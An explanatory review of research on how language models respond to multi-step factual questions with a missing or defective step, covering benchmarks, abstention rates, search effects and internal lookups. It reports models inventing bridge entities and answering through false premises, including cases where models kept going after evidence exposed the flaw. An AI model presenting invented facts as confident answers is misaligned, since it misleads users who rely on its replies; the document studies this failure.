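# How language models respond when one step of a multi-step factual question is unknown to them

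## What can a model do when one step of a factual chain is missing?

A multi-hop question is one that requires chaining two or more facts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many such questions from what they learned in training, but a model may have learned all but one of the facts it needs. It may then decline to answer, answer with a warning, or make up the missing person or place and continue. A made-up fact is hard to spot because the reader sees a fluent final answer, while the mistake is in an earlier step that the model often leaves out.

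An invented example is the question "In which city was the architect of the town hall of X born?", where X is a small Austrian town. The architect was Ida Lorenz, who was born in Graz, and this is easy to look up. The model has learned the birthplaces of many architects, but not who designed this hall.

A hop is a fact that leads from one entity to the next. The question has two hops, from the hall to the architect and from the architect to the city. Lorenz is the bridge entity because the question depends on her without naming her. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They write such a chain as r2(r1(e1)), where r1 is the relation "singer", r2 is the relation "mother" and e1 is the song. Without a value for r1(e1),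 r2 has no input. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) instead count one hop for each distinct document a model draws on, which is a poor fit for questions answered without documents.

Often there are none. In closed-book answering the model works from its training alone, and, as Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, point out, a model that lacks a fact then has no evidence to defer to. In open-book answering it has documents, or a search tool for finding them. (The similar term "closed-domain" means something else. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, use it for questions that arrive together with sufficient documents, which is a kind of open-book answering.)

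Madhwal and colleagues also use decomposition, which splits a multi-hop question into single-hop questions with slots. Here the questions would be "Who designed the town hall of X?" and "In which city was [answer 1] born?" The model's answer to the first question fills the slot in the second. If that answer is the wrong name, the model can still correctly recall where that person was born, but it will be the wrong person's birthplace.

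### How a hop can be missing

The town hall's architect is unknown to the model, but the fact exists, a search would find it, and another model may have it. Other gaps can look much the same from outside. Perhaps nobody knows who designed the hall, because the archive burned down. The question may rest on a false premise, if X never had a town hall, or be underspecified, if X has an old town hall and a new one. In the open-book case, the documents given to the model may not mention the architect.

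These distinctions matter because many tests of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge use questions that nobody could answer as put. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) is a well-known early example. A manual analysis of 100 of its unanswerable questions found open scientific disputes, speculation about the future, matters of taste, mathematical problems with too many variables, and philosophy, none of which a model could resolve by reading more. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers 20 datasets covering six situations in which a model should abstain, meaning decline to give a final answer. Only one of the six, questions about events after the model's training, depends on which model is answering, and it does not include questions about an obscure architect.

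Tests built for chains mostly follow the same pattern. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 questions for *HopRefusalBench* in which one step is unknown to anyone, rests on a false premise or lacks a necessary detail. They varied whether the defect falls at the start, middle or end of the chain. One question is about the official language of the country that will host the 2050 Olympics. No model or person knows the host country, which is the middle step of that chain.

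Deleting evidence comes closer to the town hall example, since the missing fact does exist. Xie and colleagues describe MuSiQue-Full, a variant of a widely used multi-hop dataset, as removing the text behind one sub-question while leaving the question unchanged. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (2022) does the same with a structured database, and notes that all of its unanswerable questions become answerable once the database is complete, which would not be true of false-premise questions. However, such tests measure whether a model notices a gap in material it can consult, and it has no such material when the gap is in its own memory.

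Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish flawed questions from gaps in their own knowledge. They observe that earlier categories describe the question and are the same for every model, whereas the useful next step depends on the cause, so a model should ask the user when the question is vague and search when it lacks the fact. Their knowledge questions include 1,000 from MuSiQue with the documents removed, and a question counts as beyond a model when that model gets it wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at flagging flawed questions and 29.0 at flagging its own limits, though OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a much smaller gap, 78.2 against 66.6. A wrong answer does not prove that the model is missing a step, because it can know both facts and fail to combine them. Establishing that a step is missing requires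 asking the model about each one separately.

There is also evidence that unanswerable questions and gaps in a model's knowledge show up differently in its internal activations. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of five fairly small models. The classifiers told answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but the same scores barely separated the answerable questions a model got right from those it got wrong. Vocabulary accounted for much of the near-perfect result, since a classifier that saw only the words of the question also did well. A model could therefore do very well on unanswerable questions and still fail to detect that it is missing a fact such as the architect of X.

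### What the model can reply

Suppose, then, that the model lacks only the link from hall to architect. Its reply could take any of these forms:

- Bare abstention: "I don't know."
- Abstention that names the failed hop: "I don't know who designed the town hall of X, so I can't say where the architect was born."
- Partial answer: "The town hall of X opened in 1962. I can't tell you who designed it or where that person was born."
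- Hedged answer: "Probably Vienna, but I'm not certain."
- Invented bridge entity: "Karl Brenner, who was born in Vienna, designed the town hall of X."
- Shortcut guess: "Vienna."
- Correct final answer through a wrong bridge: "Karl Brenner, who was born in Graz, designed the town hall of X."

An abstention that names the step the model couldn't resolve helps the user more than a bare one, because the user can look up that fact and ask again. The explanation can be wrong, though. Xie and colleagues separate abstentions that identify the real problem from those that are vague, give a specific but wrong reason, or stop at a step the model should have been able to resolve. Models with a search tool can also fail by using up all their searches and returning nothing.

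Three replies show different ways a model can respond to a missing step. Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to name the country hosting the 2050 edition of the competition that Cuba first entered in 1900. It identified the competition as the Olympics and stopped at the unknown host. When another question depended on the asset at the centre of the next economic bubble, the same model skipped the unknowable asset and gave a valuation method. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, asked about the first number-one pop hit by the author of the *Principia Mathematica*, connected Isaac Newton to Olivia Newton-John and gave the release date of "Magic". Because all three questions were unanswerable and the models could search, these examples don't show how a model working from memory alone behaves when it merely lacks a fact.

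Studies classify hedged answers differently. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers, while Xie and colleagues count a reply that expresses doubt but still gives an answer as a hallucination. "Probably Vienna, but I'm not certain" could therefore count as an abstention in one study and a hallucination in another, so differences in reported rates may partly reflect different definitions.

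A shortcut guess involves no architect, real or invented. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) treats a shortcut as possible when a model can answer correctly after seeing only part of the question. The name of the town might be enough if X and Graz often appear in the same texts. Or the words "architect" and "born" might be enough to bring up Vienna, whatever the building. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) looked for associations that could allow the first kind of shortcut. It counted how often the starting subject and the final answer of 3,000 chains occur together in Wikipedia and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found a strong association for some chains.

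If the model replies only "Graz", it may have recalled Lorenz without writing her name, or it may have matched a town to a nearby city.

### The arithmetic of chains

Add a hop to the example: "Which river flows through the city where the architect of the town hall of X was born?" Imagine a large set of questions of this form, on which a model gets the river right 90% of the time, the birthplace 90% of the time and the architect 50% of the time. If the hops are independent, the chance that the whole chain is right is the product of the hops' chances:

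0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405

The weak hop, the one about the architect, limits the chain's accuracy most. Raising it to 0.9 would lift the total to 0.729, while perfecting the other two hops would lift it only to 0.5. Accuracy also falls with length in chains that have no weak hop, because small errors at each step compound, as *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) points out. At 95% per hop, a four-hop chain is right about 81% of the time and a ten-hop chain about 60%.

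Real hops are not independent. The exact rule uses conditional chances:

P(all hops right) = P(hop 1) × P(hop 2, given hop 1) × P(hop 3, given hops 1 and 2)

Liu and colleagues describe this for document search, where each query contains the answer to an earlier one, and they treat multiplying a single success rate by itself as a simplification. In closed-book answers, fame is another likely source of dependence between hops. A model that has read enough to know who designed a building has probably also read something about the architect's life, so the hops tend to succeed or fail together, and the whole chain succeeds more often than the product of their separate chances. Even so, with hop chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance that all three are right must lie between 0.3, if no two hops ever fail on the same question, and 0.5, the chance of the weakest hop.

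That range concerns the chain, though, and a test usually grades the final answer. For the original two-hop question, call the chance of finding the right architect b, the chance of then giving the right birthplace n, and the chance of landing on the right city despite missing the architect g. Then:

P(final answer right) = b × n + (1 − b) × g

With b = 0.5 and n = 0.9, the product rule gives an accuracy of 0.45. If the model still names the right city in one in five of the cases where the step measured by b fails, the measured accuracy is 0.55. For the town hall of X, b is zero, so any correct answer comes from luck or a shortcut.

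In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models 967 four-hop questions, each with four answer options. They also asked each hop on its own, with the answers to earlier hops filled in. At least one hop in every chain involves arithmetic, so the questions do not test recall alone. The table compares the product of the four hop accuracies with the accuracy that Gu and colleagues measured on the whole question.

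| Model and prompt | Product of hops | Whole question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 41.7% | 49.2% | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 47.9% | 55.4% | 1.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct answer | 44.5% | 44.9% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning | 66.2% | 70.8% | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written reasoning | 67.1% | 73.1% | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, written reasoning | 65.4% | 72.6% | 1.11 |

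*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio. It is 1 when accuracy on the combined task equals the product, and below 1 when accuracy is lower.

The product seems to be a decent approximation here, but partly because errors cancel. Even when models got all four hops right separately, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. A good share of the correct answers must therefore have come from chains with at least one failed hop. This can easily happen with four answer options, since a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. When GPT-5.4 had to produce the answer itself, without options or written reasoning, its score fell from 49.2% to 22.9%, though the second score counts only answers that match the expected wording exactly.

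The evidence is mixed on how often a wrong bridge leads to a right answer when there are no options to pick from. *MoreHopQA* (2024) reports that on 28.7% of its questions, GPT-4 answered the two-hop question correctly but failed at least one of its sub-questions. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, but "unfaithful" there means straying from the supplied text, which can include substituting a true fact from memory. *StepGap* (2026) used an automatic checker that flagged unsupported steps behind 12 of 13 correct answers and 56 of 69 wrong ones, so the flag hardly distinguishes the two groups. By contrast, Yadav and colleagues annotated 1,440 responses by hand and dropped those where the documents lacked the answer. In the remaining 1,080, correct answers came almost exclusively from chains in which every hop was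 right.

The models had documents in all four studies, so none of the studies gives a rate for closed-book questions. That rate must depend a lot on how many answers are plausible. For example, if the question asks for the architect's country of birth instead of the city, almost any Austrian architect the model invents would lead to the right answer.

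## How often do models answer anyway when a step is missing?

Models answer anyway more often than not, at least when nobody could supply the missing step. Xie and colleagues asked ten recent models the 889 unanswerable questions in HopRefusalBench, with no search tool and with thinking modes switched off. Depending on the model, 47% to 75% of replies answered as if every step were sound. Two other kinds of test, which delete a document or plant a false premise, used older and mostly weaker models, but they help explain why a model answers despite a missing step.

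### Deleting a document

The simplest way to make a step unknown is to remove the text that answers it. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) contains about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built by joining single-hop questions that are each answered by a Wikipedia paragraph. Each multi-hop question comes with 20 paragraphs, most of them distractors. A larger version, MuSiQue-Full, adds an unanswerable counterpart to each question. To create it, the researchers picked one hop at random and rebuilt the set of paragraphs so that none contained the answer to that hop.

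One of their questions is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" If the first hop is randomly selected for removal, distractors replace every paragraph that mentions Sam Nujoma. The question's wording stays the same, so a model can tell the two versions apart only by reading the paragraphs.

The model has to judge whether the paragraphs are sufficient and, if they are, answer the question. Trivedi and colleagues score each answerable question together with its unanswerable twin. A model that misjudges either one gets zero for the pair. Otherwise, it gets the score for its answer to the answerable question. A model that always answers or always abstains therefore scores zero. One of the researchers checked 50 items by hand and agreed with the answerability label on 45.

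However, that label is based only on the paragraphs, not on what the model learned in training. A model that remembers Nujoma from training can still work out that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him, and the scoring counts this as a failure to notice the gap. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, drop the fixed label for this reason. They show a model the same three-hop MuSiQue question with different subsets of its supporting paragraphs and sample several answers each time. They measure how sufficient the evidence is by how often the model answers correctly, so the same paragraphs can be enough for one model and too few for another.

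Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, came closer to isolating a fact the model lacks. ("Masking" refers to the attention mask that stops a model from looking ahead in its input.) They removed the first-hop document from MuSiQue's answerable questions, and separately asked the model the first-hop question with no documents. If the model failed, then after the deletion it no longer had the fact in its memory or its input.

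The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions before and after the deletion. Qwen2.5 7B and Flan-T5 XL are small open models, and "fine-tuned" means Huang and colleagues trained the model further on MuSiQue.

| Model and set-up | First-hop fact not in memory | First-hop fact in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, answer only | 26.0% → 20.8% | 33.6% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written reasoning | 40.3% → 14.8% | 40.2% → 30.0% |
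| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.5% → 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned, two-way attention | 70.9% → 37.7% | 62.1% → 52.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 53.8% → 39.1% | 51.1% → 46.8% |

When the model had the missing fact in memory, it often used it, despite instructions to use only the documents. More surprisingly, the fine-tuned Qwen model still answered 36.2% of the questions correctly with no access to the bridge entity, more than half its original score. On four-hop questions, its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.2% to 57.2%.

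The last document is still there and contains the final answer, which explains this better than memory of the whole chain does. With no documents, the untuned Qwen model answered only 8.3% of the questions correctly, so memory can't explain much of it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. If the paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, a model can pick out the novel without working out that Kurt Vonnegut wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

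They also give the arithmetic behind this kind of shortcut. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k hops succeeds with probability at most p^k, while the shortcut succeeds with probability r however long the chain is. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.45, the shortcut is more likely to succeed from four hops on, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Trivedi and colleagues filtered out questions that allowed the shortcut, but when they repeated the filter with models trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the final hops failed it.

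Huang and colleagues measured accuracy in the deletion experiment, counting both "I don't know" and a wrong name as zero, so their results don't show how often the models abstained. Their prompt also offered no way to decline. With written reasoning, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 14.8%, a drop that could consist mostly of wrong guesses or include many abstentions. The fine-tuned models had trained on almost 20,000 questions that all had answers, which gave them no examples of abstaining.

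### Planting a false premise

When a question has a false premise, there is no correct answer to recall, and the right response is to object to the premise. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 such questions, ten for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects. One asks which Iranian won the 125 kg freestyle wrestling title at the Games where Zahra Nemati first carried the flag. The first step correctly leads to Rio in 2016, but no Iranian won that event there. Hassan Yazdani, one of the answer options, won gold in Rio at 74 kg.

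Each question has three plausible wrong answers and the option "I do not know", which is always correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted the questions from Wikipedia pages. One reviewer then selected questions and often rewrote them, and another checked that the supposed falsehood was actually false.

In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" on 46% of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro on 29% and GPT-4o on 23%. Three small open models chose it on between 5% and 19%. Picking an option at random would give 25%, so four of the six models chose it less often than chance, evidently because the other options were plausible names.

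A model can choose "I do not know" without noticing the falsehood, so Shafiei and colleagues asked the models that chose it whether they lacked the knowledge or thought the question was wrong. The three large models scored between 23% and 26% on this follow-up, and the small ones between 1% and 6%. GPT-4o scored higher on the follow-up than on the first question, so these percentages can't be shares of all 700 questions and are presumably shares of the "I do not know" answers. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the false premise in about 11% of all questions (0.46 × 0.23), and the models that chose "I do not know" mostly said they lacked the knowledge.

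The answer format may have mattered for some models. When the researchers asked for a brief explanation along with the answer, Gemini fell from 29% to 18%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 46%.

The wording of the question probably contributes too. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with single-hop questions about concepts that don't exist. Its six main models made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept means, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists. A question with a false premise early in a chain resembles the first kind, because it assumes the premise and asks about a later step.

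In *PhantomBench*, models that often abstained on non-existent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate of invention may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain. MultiHoax can't detect this because it has no answerable questions. A model that always chose "I do not know" would get a perfect score on its first task.

### Three causes and three positions

HopRefusalBench requires free-form answers. Of its 889 questions, 486 contain a false premise, 317 depend on something nobody knows and 86 leave out a necessary detail. The defect is at the start of the chain in 216 questions, in the middle in 231 and at the end in 442.

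To build the multi-step questions, Xie and colleagues took single-step unanswerable questions from existing collections and extended them along Wikipedia's hyperlinks. They added sound steps leading up to the defect, further steps that depend on it, or both, so the defect falls at the end, start or middle of the chain. A language model then merged the two to five steps into a single question that names only the starting entity. In a manual check, 80 of 89 sampled questions met all the core quality criteria.

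Most of the results concern three of the six outcome classes. In a right-reason abstention, the model identifies the actual defect and either declines, asks for clarification or qualifies its answer so that it doesn't rely on the defective step. In an answer through the defect, the model accepts that step, even if it expresses doubt along the way. In an exhausted search, the model uses all its searches and returns nothing. The other three classes are abstentions that are vague, give a wrong reason or stop at a sound step.

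The ten models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and eight open-weight models from the Chinese developers Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). Xie and colleagues asked each question as written, without indicating that the models could abstain. They then repeated the test with a search tool that returned three documents per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with a limit of eight searches.

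| Model | Right reason, no search | Answered, no search | Right reason, search | Answered, search | Exhausted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 52.9% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 47.4% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 58.7% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% | 60.6% | 18.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 47.2% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
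| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% | 59.3% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 64.2% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 68.8% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 72.0% | 15.6% | 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 74.6% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

Without search, the ten models identified the defect in 24.5% to 41.4% of cases and answered anyway in 47.2% to 74.6%. In the remaining cases, they declined to answer but gave a vague or mistaken reason. These refusals ranged from 1% of replies for GLM-5.1 to 18% for Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.6-27B answered anyway least often but ranked only fifth in declining for the right reason, so its low rate of invented answers is partly due to these refusals.

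Like MultiHoax, HopRefusalBench contains no answerable questions, so it can't show how often these models decline questions they should answer. Its scoring partly makes up for this by requiring the right reason for declining, so a model that said "I don't know" to everything would get no credit.

### What search changes

Right-reason abstention fell for nine of the ten models when they had a search tool, even though they could have used it to check the doubtful step. The exception was Qwen3.5-397B, which rose from 41.4% to 42.9%, the best result with search.

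Xie and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same questions with and without search. Search eliminated between 20.4% and 67.3% of the models' correct abstentions and corrected between 4.2% and 16.9% of their failures without it. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Qwen3.5-397B correctly abstained on about 368 questions without search. With search, it lost about 75 of those (20.4%) but gained about 88 of the other 521 (16.9%), which left it with more correct abstentions overall. Qwen3.6-27B started with about 306, lost about 206 and gained only about 44.

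Some of this switching may be ordinary variation between runs. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so there was no second run without search to show how many responses would change by chance. But chance alone wouldn't lower nine of the ten totals, several by more than ten percentage points.

One question is which sports team is the most valuable in the same league as the team Bo Jackson currently plays for, but Jackson retired in the 1990s. Without search, Kimi-K2.5 pointed this out. With search, it correctly found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, but treated this as evidence that he was a current member of the team and named the most valuable team in that league.

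#### Fewer answers, more unfinished searches

Search also seems to help in the table. On average, the ten models answered despite the defect 44% of the time with search, down from 61% without it. But they also abstained for the right reason less often, 23% of the time instead of 33%, and 31% of outcomes were exhausted searches.

With search, the share of questions that GLM-5.1 answered despite the defect fell from 74.6% to 35.5%, but it ran out of searches on 50.4% of the questions. In the runs it finished, it answered despite the defect 72% of the time (35.5 ÷ 49.6), almost the same as without search. The same calculation gives an increase for seven models (from 47% to 61% for Claude Sonnet 5, for example), no change for Qwen3.5-397B, and a decrease for only the two GLM models. This comparison is rough because the finished runs aren't a random sample of the questions, but it shows little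 sign that search made the models better at recognising a defect.

A user who gets no reply avoids a false one but learns nothing about what went wrong. The split between invented answers, abstentions and missing replies also depends on the test's rules. Xie and colleagues didn't ask a model for a final answer once it had used its eight searches. If they had, some of those runs would presumably have ended in invented answers and others in abstentions.

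Both failures occurred on a question about the last major colony of the country that pioneered factory production. Its wording also implies that Galileo's best-known invention powered the factories, but Galileo didn't invent the steam engine. Qwen3.5-397B took the country to be Great Britain and answered "Hong Kong". DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched eight times and returned no answer.

#### Finding the defect and stopping

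When models with search abstained, they gave the right reason in 84.7% to 98.4% of cases, with GLM-5.1 the highest at 123 of 125. Xie and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is declining to answer, and that identifying the problem is comparatively easy.

Their search records only partly support this. For every run that didn't exhaust its searches, a judge model looked for the first point at which the model had read or stated enough to identify the defect. Such a point existed in 41% to 60% of those runs, depending on the model. In many of the others, the model may never have found the defect, and the high share of correct reasons among abstentions is not evidence about those runs.

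Even when a retrieved document exposed the defect, models searched further and then answered anyway between 15.8% and 42.4% of the time. When asked about Isaac Newton's first number-one hit, for example, GPT-5.4 had enough evidence of the defect after its first turn, but it produced another 15,248 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and then answered.

### A second test of search

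Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested the effect of search on 1,188 questions, mostly simpler than those in HopRefusalBench, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Half of the questions are answerable, whereas HopRefusalBench has no answerable questions. The researchers matched the answerable and unanswerable questions for topic and length.

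Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable half, the reported average abstention rate fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper gives these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, which sound larger than the differences of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

The drop in abstention is also less widespread than the average suggests. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2% on average. One of those eight, Kimi-K2, rose by half a point. The direction agrees with HopRefusalBench, but the effect is much smaller for most models. The nine individual scores without search average 53.6%, slightly below the reported figure.

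Several differences could account for this. The chained questions give a model more correct facts to retrieve before or after the defect, and more reasons to keep searching. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also count caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstentions and don't require a model to give the right reason for abstaining, so a reply could pass their test and fail the stricter one.

OpenAI's o4-mini got worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions as the researchers raised its limit from 0 to 19 searches. Its abstention rate on these questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable ones levelled off at around seven searches.

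One proposed explanation for why models answer unanswerable questions is that documents mostly record what people know and seldom mention what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for such questions indicated a problem with the question. The six models examined abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated a problem, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. This correlation may not be causal, since some questions may be easier both to refute and to recognise as flawed. Adding ten artificial documents per question that pointed out the problem raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search tool ranked them too low for the models to see.

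### Where the chain breaks

The position of the defect made a large difference in HopRefusalBench. With search, the models abstained for the right reason on an average of 32% of questions with a defect at the end, 17% with one at the start and 11% with one in the middle. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 38.5% for defects at the end to 7.8% for defects in the middle, where it answered 90.9% of the questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the two GLM models identified a middle defect only 3.5% to 5.2% of the time. The middle was the hardest position for all ten models except Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, which did slightly worse with defects at the start.

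Xie and colleagues attribute this to whether more steps follow the defective one. If so, the model can move on to them, but if the impossible step comes last, it has nothing left to do except address the problem. One of their questions with a defective middle step requires the model to identify a real bacterium that removes cadmium, then name the method of soil cultivation it would most transform if it eventually came into large-scale use. Kimi-K2.6 identified the bacterium and answered "paddy rice cultivation", as though the future effect were a known fact.

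In tests by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, but not after a series of unanswerable ones. Successfully completing several steps of a single question might also make a model less likely to abstain on the next step.

Length may also explain at least part of the gap. A middle defect needs a sound step on each side, so those questions should have at least three steps, while many of the others have two. Longer chains were generally harder, and GPT-5.4's right-reason rate was 38.2% on two-step questions but 19.0% on three-step ones. The mix of causes is less likely to explain the difference between middle and end, since false premises make up 59% of the questions in both groups. They make up only 41% of the questions with a defect at the start, which probably makes that position look somewhat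 harder than it is.

Each model's usual way of failing also became more common on questions with more steps. Between two and five steps, Kimi-K2.6's share of exhausted searches rose from 15.5% to 63.3%. GPT-5.4 almost never exhausted its search, and the share of questions it answered rose from 59.3% to 76.0%. There are only 79 five-step questions, so small differences at that length mean little.

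All ten models did best on false premises, with right-reason rates between 17.1% and 59.0% when they could search. The range was 11.0% to 27.4% on questions that nobody can answer, and 1.2% to 11.6% on questions with a missing detail. There were only 86 missing-detail questions, so 1.2% is a single success. The order makes sense because a document can directly contradict a false premise, but a model is unlikely to find one stating that a fact is unknown, and can keep searching. A missing detail is easy to fill in without noticing. For example, one question asks which criteria "we" had to meet when "we" adopted the euro instead of the pound, without specifying who "we" are. Qwen3.5-397B assumed the United Kingdom both with and without search.

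### How far the rates can be trusted

HopRefusalBench tested all ten models with thinking modes off, though many people now use such models with thinking on. Turning thinking on may not fix the problem, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

The HopRefusalBench figures also come from models that were given no instruction about abstaining. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found that telling models with search that they could abstain raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable half of the questions fell by less than two percentage points. A deployed system with such instructions might therefore answer defective questions less often than the HopRefusalBench figures suggest, although nobody has tried the same prompts on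 that benchmark's chained questions.

Both studies used a language model to classify the replies. HopRefusalBench used GLM-5.1, which was also one of the ten models tested. Its labels matched a human reviewer's on 75 of 86 replies (87.2%). It identified every reply that the reviewer judged to have answered despite the defect, but about 12% of the replies it put in that class belonged elsewhere, so the true rates of answering despite the defect may be a little lower. In the *Over-Searching* study, the model's labels matched a human's on 84 of 100 replies.

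The old copy of Wikipedia seems to matter less. When Xie and colleagues reran Qwen3.5-397B with a 2019 copy that matched the source of their questions, its right-reason rate rose from 42.9% to 44.4%. But this model rarely used up its searches, so the result may not hold for the six models that did so on a third or more of the questions.

The largest uncertainty concerns questions like the one about the town hall of X. The architect's name exists but the model doesn't know it, and the wording gives no sign of a problem, whereas it does when someone asks about the 2050 Olympics or a tiger's eggs. The model would have to notice that it doesn't know the answer. In the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash did much worse at this than at spotting flawed questions. Models might therefore invent an architect even more often than they invent an Olympic host. Search should have the opposite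 effect here, because the architect's name can be found.

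## What happens inside a model when it does not know a step?

A language model can recall a bridge entity and look up a fact about it without writing the entity's name. When the recall fails, the failure is often detectable in the model's activations, but the model may still answer. Researchers have mostly studied how models chain facts separately from whether they abstain from answering, so any account of how the two combine in the question about the town hall of X is partly inference.

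### Two lookups in a single pass

A model runs the question through a stack of layers before it produces the first word of a reply. Every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer adds to. Attention heads add information from other tokens. MLP sublayers, small neural networks that work on one token at a time, seem to supply many of the facts.

To reply "Graz" straight away, the model has to retrieve the architect's name, Ida Lorenz, in one layer and her birthplace in a later one. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) points out that if only the early layers store the birthplace, the model retrieves the name too late to look up where she was born.

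In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for both lookups in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using 45,595 prompts like the one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". To test the first lookup, they replaced another song, such as "Thriller", with "Superstition". In about 70% of cases, the hidden state at the end of the title then pointed more strongly to the name Stevie Wonder. To test the second, they artificially strengthened the model's recall of Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

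Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if each were a coin flip. But one effect occurred in about 70% of cases and the other in about 60%, so they would coincide about 42% of the time even if they were independent. The rate varied widely by type of question, and for up to 23% of the 52 types, evidence of the full chain appeared more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first lookup but not at the second.

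*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

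Because the copy is imperfect, the researchers tested the result on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital did not, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap shows that the second lookup can work as well with a wrong intermediate answer as with the right one. If the question about the town hall activated features for some other architect, the model would presumably give that architect's birthplace. The example doesn't show how common such chains are, because the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even in this example, the model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step chain.

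#### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bridge entity becomes readable in an earlier layer than the final answer, as it would if models always worked through a chain in order. They used two small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and questions of two to four hops. They copied a hidden state from the question into a slot in a different prompt, where the model describes whatever the slot contains, and recorded the earliest layer at which the model named each entity.

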